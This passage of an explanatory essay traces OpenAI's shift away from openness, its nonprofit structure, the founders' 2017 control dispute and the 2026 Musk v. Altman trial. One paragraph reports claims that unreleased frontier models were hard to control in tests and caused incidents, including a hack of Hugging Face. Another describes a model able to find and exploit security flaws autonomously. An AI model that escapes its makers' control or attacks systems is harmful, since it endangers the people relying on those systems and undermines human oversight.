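OpenAI kept releasing some smaller models, such as the speech-transcription model Whisper in 2022, but it released no new open-weight language model for more than five years after GPT-2. In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek had impressed the industry with an open-weight model, a Reddit user asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider publishing weights and research. Altman answered that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that changing the strategy was not the highest priority.

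On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two models that can reason through problems step by step. It published their weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The larger model runs on a single high-end Nvidia chip and the smaller on a good laptop. Heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models* notes that OpenAI had postponed the release in July over security concerns, and suggests that the company mainly wanted to answer competition from China.

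The company's executives explained the release in commercial terms. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that startups and developers wanted to customise models and run them where they had full control of their data. Brockman told reporters that the open models were "complementary" to OpenAI's other products (Fortune, 2025). Neither man mentioned preventing a concentration of power in these remarks.

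OpenAI followed these in October 2025 with gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models that check content against written rules. In 2026, a user on OpenAI's forum asked for another general model in the thread *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*. The requested model would have 48 billion parameters and learn from the closed GPT-5.5.

### Abandoned, or always temporary

Musk has long held that OpenAI abandoned its purpose. "Not what I intended at all", he wrote in early 2023 (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI says its openness was always going to narrow, and the private record mostly supports the company. Altman, Sutskever and Brockman all wrote about limits on openness between June 2015 and March 2016, when OpenAI had no product to protect, and Musk did not object to any of these limits. So they did not invent the limits later to excuse a commercial decision.

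They had, however, planned an exception for danger. According to Sutskever, OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 mainly because of competition, although it had once promised not to keep information private for private benefit. The company could reply that a commercial lead funds its mission and so benefits everyone, but that reasoning would justify almost any secret. Danger also does not easily explain why OpenAI had still not released GPT-3 by August 2025, when it gave away much more capable models.

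Sutskever's admission of error also fits poorly with the claim that openness was always meant to be temporary, since someone who had planned all along to stop sharing would have had little error to admit. Perhaps he meant that OpenAI had shared too much for too long. If so, he and Altman expressed opposite regrets less than two years apart.

The fairest reading is that the founders always expected OpenAI to become less open, but it did so sooner than the dangers required and largely for a reason they had ruled out. The promise that everyone would benefit changed least, and it is also the hardest to check.

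### Where things stand in late 2026

Other companies now supply most of the leading open-weight models. On 1 September 2026, the top four models on a widely used index of ability were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla estimates that open models take about four months to match closed ones. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, estimates two to five months, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). Most of the popular open models on the site are Chinese, including Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and DeepSeek's models. Developers have built more than 170,000 other models from Qwen alone.

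These models are less open than the term "open source" implies. Mozilla examined 16 notable releases, and none included the training data information that the standard definition of open source requires. The best open models also need expensive hardware. On the index, the strongest model that fits on one graphics chip scored 23 points below the leader, while the strongest that fits on one server scored ten points below.

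OpenAI mainly distributes AI through its products. In its 2024 reply to Musk, it cited the free version of ChatGPT, used by hundreds of millions of people, as evidence that it was pursuing its mission. In autumn 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 worldwide in ChatGPT and sold GPT-6.1 Sol, a model close in ability to its flagship Astra, for a fifth of Astra's standard developer price. Far more people can use these products than could run a model themselves.

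Altman still describes the aim much as he did in 2015. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that either "a small handful of companies" would control superintelligence or people would hold power in a decentralised way, and that OpenAI wanted to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". He promised to resist the concentration of power "in the hands of the few", a phrase that was in his private draft of the 2015 announcement but not the published version. He also called the old worry about GPT-2 misplaced, though he said it led OpenAI to release models gradually and learn from how people use them. But he could imagine times when OpenAI would have to give up "some empowerment for more resilience".

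The Decoder noticed that Altman's alternative to concentrated power was giving people access, rather than having a variety of competing providers. This would let OpenAI remain at the centre. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* criticises a post from earlier that month in which Altman wanted the democratic process to remain "more powerful than companies". OpenAI had lobbied against a Californian AI safety bill and to weaken the European Union's AI Act, although Altman had told Musk in 2015 that the project would support all regulation.

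The most capable models may never reach the public. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who told her that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to control them in tests. Staff are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some want to stop training new ones. Keeping models internal might protect the public from misuse, but it would leave the strongest AI with its makers. It might also be unsafe, since Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's worst incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

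Both companies have also begun to withhold some of what their models discover. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, consulted it on what to disclose, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and urged a faster move to newer standards without them. This is much closer than GPT-4 to the case Brockman had in mind in 2016, because publishing the methods could help attackers before defenders were ready. The companies accept that others may make similar discoveries, so secrecy can only give defenders more time. They plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027.

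### Access that a company can withdraw

OpenAI has a better answer to Levy's question about Dr. Evil if Dr. Evil has to use its computers. The company can then close his account or change the model, but nobody can recall weights he has downloaded. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, shows how important this control has become. The company judged that Astra, with the right tools, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It released Astra with stronger safeguards, which users could have tried to strip out if it had released the weights instead.

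But the founders were most afraid of an owner whom nobody could counteract, and giving people access does little to prevent that. The users' AIs all run on the owner's machines, so if OpenAI or someone who had seized control of it misused its best model, they could start by switching off everyone else's. A government may also influence who gets access. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Says Powerful New Model to Launch Publicly on Thursday* reported that the US government had just approved a broader release of GPT-5.6 when OpenAI announced the model's public launch in 2026.

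Competition helps, because customers OpenAI cuts off can go to Anthropic or Google, and those companies could use their own AIs against a rival's. But these are still a few AI systems controlled by big corporations, an arrangement the founders discussed over dinner in 2015 and decided was less safe than having many independent ones.

Open-weight models come closer to what Altman promised Levy, because their users don't depend on the maker's goodwill. Whether they could restrain a powerful owner depends on how far behind they are. The usual estimate of four months compares them with released models. If a company's best internal model were another three or four months ahead, which is only a guess, its real lead would be seven or eight months. Roughly that much time passed between any AI first succeeding on the British institute's easier test network and OpenAI's models breaking into its hardest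 one. People can keep the weights they already have, but open models will stay this close only while their developers keep releasing new ones, and any developer could stop, as OpenAI did after GPT-2.

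## Nonprofit control and the dispute over it

Altman told Levy that OpenAI, unlike Google, would have no shareholders to enrich. OpenAI also promised in its launch announcement "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders". By the spring of 2026, OpenAI had shareholders, and Musk was in court over the change.

An American nonprofit has no owners. It can pay its staff and earn a surplus, but it cannot distribute that surplus to investors, and its directors must serve the purpose in its founding documents. So nobody could buy shares in OpenAI and press it to rush out a product. This protected OpenAI, but being a nonprofit did not guarantee it money or good judgement, and its directors still had to decide what its purpose required.

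Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who studies the ethics of automation, raised this last problem within days of the launch. He told MIT Technology Review (2015) that OpenAI said it wanted a good outcome for all, "but who gets to define what the good outcome is?" Some of its backers had well-known libertarian views that the public might not share. Lin also questioned the ethics of Tesla testing unfinished self-driving software on public roads, and said things could go wrong even without a financial incentive.

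The founders' private answer to Lin's question was a small board that would not be accountable to the public. In November 2015, Altman planned for himself, Musk and Sutskever to sit on the board and for the board to elect two outsiders by majority vote.

The nonprofit form did not remove private gain either. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show that the first recruits' offers included a small share in the startups that Y Combinator funded while they worked at OpenAI. Musk complained on 20 November that this stock "muddies the alignment of incentives". He thought it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders. Three weeks after Musk expressed these doubts, his co-chair, Altman, praised the nonprofit form to Levy.

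### The money runs short

The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI. Together, these are roughly a seventh of the $1 billion it had announced. Musk tweeted in 2023 that he had donated about $100 million, though Fortune noted that doubts later arose about the amount. Reports of the trial put his donations at $38 million.

The nonprofit had more trouble affording computing power than anything else it needed. In June 2017 Sutskever explained to Musk why the cost was rising. Laboratories had once used large clusters to run many experiments at the same time, which helped only a little, so a university could compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of chips in one experiment, so they could run an experiment a hundred times bigger in the same amount of time. Sutskever attributed 95% of progress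 to running big experiments quickly, and he thought the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger than before.

OpenAI says the founders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year. The founders' published emails from that year are less definite. In July, Sutskever asked for 5,000 graphics chips instead of 600, which would cost up to $12 million, plus $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. He expected hardware spending to grow exponentially, but thought AGI might need less than $10 billion of hardware in total. The first published email to use the phrase "billions per year" is one Musk sent in December 2018.

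Donations were unlikely to keep up with exponential growth. In September 2017, Altman saw a definite path to raising tens of millions of dollars, while Brockman and Sutskever believed a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions. Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, reported both estimates to Musk.

Sutskever's July email also proposed something at odds with the founding plan. He wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", partly through exclusive access to chips from the startup Cerebras, which he thought would put OpenAI "far ahead of the competition". Sixteen months earlier, Brockman's defence of the plan had relied on agents being about equal in ability. Sutskever could reply that OpenAI was still far behind Google and had to catch up first, but an overwhelming advantage would go further than that.

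### Who would control OpenAI

Much of what is known about the negotiations that followed comes from OpenAI, which published its account in March and December 2024 while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit. The email archive marks which messages OpenAI released and which come from court filings, so readers can check parts of the company's account.

On 13 July 2017, after a meeting with Musk, Brockman texted Zilis that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right for the early days but perhaps no longer was. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Musk forwarded an article about China's ambitions in AI and called them "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied with a sequence in which OpenAI would be a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company making AI and hardware from 2018, and a government project at some unknown date. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat leading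 players of the video game Dota 2 in one-on-one matches, and Musk wrote that it was time for the next step.

The founders could not agree on who would be in charge. On 28 August, Zilis summarised Brockman's and Sutskever's concerns for Musk in an email from the court filings. They could accept Musk having nearly full control for two or three years if he gave the company enough of his time, but they insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that Zilis should encourage them to start their own company.

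Musk nevertheless kept negotiating. A text message of 4 September, which OpenAI attributes to Zilis and the archive to Brockman, described him as "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50–60% of the new company. According to OpenAI (2024), he said on a call that he did not care about equity for himself but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. No published message confirms that remark.

Musk set out his plan for the board on 13 September. He would have the right to appoint four directors, and Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would have three seats between them. The board would then grow to 12 or, more probably, 16 members, and at 16 he would have a quarter of the votes. OpenAI's narrative quotes his statement that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" and leaves out the rest of the sentence, "but this will change quickly", although it prints the whole email further down.

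However, Musk's rules could have prevented the change. Nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, any two of his four appointees could have blocked every new director and so preserved his majority. He may not have intended this, but his colleagues would have had no assurance beyond his word.

OpenAI says that on 15 September, Musk had his wealth manager register a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. It was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests.

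Five days later Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", signed by himself and Brockman. They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want this, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. He believed that the founders' greatest protection was their ability to walk out. They disagreed, because the company would matter much more than any individual once it was close to AGI. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They shared this fear, and therefore thought it a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

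Less than two years after the launch, two founders were using the argument for OpenAI against its main donor. They also had doubts about Altman, which OpenAI leaves out of its account. They said his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his "political goals". They admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had kept them from challenging Musk over control.

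Musk replied within nine minutes that discussions were over. He said the others could leave or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding it until they made "a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he was a fool paying for their startup. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. On 22 September, Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to keep the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee not to "go off doing something else". Her message appears in the court filings but not in OpenAI's narrative. It is some of the best evidence for Musk's later claim that he had supported OpenAI on the understanding that it would remain a nonprofit.

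### The Tesla proposal and Musk's exit

OpenAI still needed money and considered an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. Members of its safety team worried about unintended effects, and Musk refused to support the offering. On 31 January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google".

Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, made an argument to Musk that also bears on the openness half of the founding plan. He said Google could copy any published advance and immediately apply it at a scale OpenAI could not afford, so OpenAI might be making things worse by doing open research without the money to compete, and helping Google "for free". He doubted that a for-profit OpenAI could catch up either, and proposed that it attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow". Tesla would use OpenAI's expertise to finish its self-driving software, sell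 many more vehicles and spend the proceeds on AI. Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman and called it "exactly right", though he thought even Tesla had only a small chance of becoming a counterweight to Google.

According to OpenAI, its team did not want to work at Tesla. Sutskever and Brockman had objected in September to buying Cerebras through Tesla, because Tesla had a duty to maximise its shareholders' returns. Altman had made a similar point about Google in 2015. Brockman wanted to expand OpenAI instead. He called the "moral high ground" its biggest tool and wrote that to keep it they must try their "best to remain a non-profit".

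Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI says that he told its staff in a farewell meeting to pursue their own way of raising billions of dollars a year. It also says that he had withheld funding during the 2017 talks and that Hoffman covered salaries during that period. Musk's email of 20 September 2017 supports the claim that he withheld funding, but the published collection has no email from the time about the farewell meeting or Hoffman's help.

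### From a capped profit to ordinary shares

OpenAI has had three structures, and Musk's unused proposal would have been another.

| Structure | Who had the last word | What investors could earn |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, 2015 | The nonprofit's directors | Nothing, since it had only donors |
| Musk's proposal, September 2017 | Musk at first, then perhaps a larger board | Ordinary shares, most of them his |
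| Capped-profit company, 2019 | The nonprofit's directors | A limited return, up to 100 times the investment in the first round |
| Public benefit corporation, 2025 | The nonprofit, by appointing and dismissing the company's directors | Ordinary shares with no cap |

OpenAI (2019) announced the capped-profit company, OpenAI LP, on 11 March 2019. Someone who invested $10 million in the first round could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. The company's first duty was to the Charter, and investors agreed in writing that this duty came before their returns. Only a minority of directors could own a stake at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

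This was a serious attempt to admit investors while keeping Altman's 2015 promise. Altman had sent Musk a draft of the announcement five days earlier that was more candid than the final version about becoming a for-profit. The founders said in a sentence they later removed that they had considered it but "were afraid that doing so would mean giving up our mission".

Microsoft became OpenAI's largest investor. In September 2016 it had offered the nonprofit $60 million of computing for $10 million if OpenAI would help promote its products. Musk wrote that the terms made him "feel nauseous", and accepted a deal only after Microsoft dropped the promotion requirement. From 2019 Microsoft invested more than $13 billion and reportedly claimed about 49% of OpenAI's profits, according to The Decoder. Musk complained in 2023 that OpenAI had become a "maximum-profit company effectively controlled by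 Microsoft", as Fortune reported. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, disputed this, and they were formally right because the nonprofit's board could still dismiss Altman.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors, including Sutskever, voted to remove Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They gave no example in public. Brockman resigned in protest, and Microsoft offered to hire both men and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to take the offer unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed their letter and said he regretted his part in the removal. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

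The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no shareholder could outvote them. But they depended on employees whose equity was worth far more with Altman in charge, and on a company that owned the computers and could hire the whole staff. The episode suggests that a nonprofit can lose the business it controls by using that control. It is weaker evidence of what would happen in a safety emergency, since the board never told the staff of any danger that might have won them over. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about product safety.

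OpenAI next planned to separate the business from the nonprofit completely. In May 2025 it settled for a compromise, and it completed the restructuring on 28 October. The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, worth around $135 billion, and access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any AGI, according to Fortune (2025). The board's chair, Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the foundation's shares were worth about $130 billion. At those values, the company was worth $500 billion and the foundation owned about 26% of it. The foundation would receive more shares if the company reached a valuation milestone.

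The foundation owns a minority of the company's shares but controls it through the right to appoint and remove its directors. The foundation's safety and security committee can also stop the release of a model. These formal powers are substantial, and stronger than those of most charities that own part of a business. However, the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so largely the same people run the company and would have to restrain it.

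The nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the cap. If the first-round investor's $10 million stake had grown to $3 billion, the nonprofit would have received $2 billion of that under the 2019 rules, whereas an owner of ordinary shares keeps the full $3 billion. The foundation now owns about a quarter of the company, subject to later share issues, however valuable the company becomes. Under the old rules it would have received nearly all the value in the extreme case the founders had in mind. Taylor presented the exchange as an advantage because the foundation would have "major resources before AGI arrives", and the foundation promised an initial $25 billion for health and for making AI safer. His argument is reasonable if OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company, but much less persuasive if AGI creates wealth on the scale that OpenAI used to justify the cap.

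### Musk v. Altman

By the time Musk went to court, he was also a competitor of OpenAI. According to OpenAI, he formed the AI company xAI as a public benefit corporation on 9 March 2023. Two weeks later he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI points out that it alone had a system at that level, so the pause would have applied only to it.

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew the case, and filed a new one in federal court that August. He accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity he had funded and enriching themselves, and he accused Microsoft of helping them. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), he wanted up to $134 billion in "ill-gotten gains" and the removal of both men. He also asked the court to end OpenAI's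 for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

The trial took place in Oakland in April and May 2026. Musk testified that he had meant OpenAI to be an "open-source nonprofit", the opposite of Google. His testimony matches what he and Altman told Levy, but leaves out his 2015 proposal for an ordinary company, his 2016 reply of "Yup" to the idea of becoming less open, and the corporation he registered in 2017. OpenAI's lawyers argued that his donations had come without conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. They also argued that Musk would have accepted a for-profit if he controlled it.

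That last point undermines Musk's account of his motives more than it rebuts his claim. Someone can agree to convert a charity on certain terms, not get them, and still reasonably expect it to remain a charity, especially if its leaders have just assured him that it will. Several witnesses called Altman dishonest, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that he had "hardly emerged unscathed".

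The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise or whether anyone had enriched himself at the nonprofit's expense. The verdict form shows that jurors answered only questions about the time limits. On 18 May, after two hours, all nine found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding. She said there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

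OpenAI had to show that any harm occurred before a certain date, which The American Bazaar gives as 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 or 14 November 2021, depending on the count. Musk could point to a text he sent Altman in October 2022, after all three dates, calling OpenAI's $20 billion valuation "a bait and switch". But Zilis had told him in March 2018 that Altman was considering a scheme to give corporate investors a capped return. A year later, Altman sent him the draft announcement of the capped-profit company, and the only change Musk asked for was to say that he had no financial interest in it. The jurors did not explain which evidence persuaded them.

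Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He wrote that nobody who had followed the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, and that "the only question is WHEN they did it!", which the jury had decided. He also argued that the ruling would discourage charitable giving by setting a precedent for looting charities. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor at Syracuse, thought findings like the jury's could be appealed only in "a very rare circumstance", because the rule is usually clear (Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*).

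It is unclear whether Musk has since filed the appeal. A 26 November article on 凤凰网, drawing on Reuters, mentions his defeat in Oakland but no appeal. The article is about another case, in which his companies X Corp and SpaceXAI accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the AI chatbot market. Apple settled in September, and a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, will hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027. That case concerns competition, so it will not settle what OpenAI owed the people who funded it as a charity.
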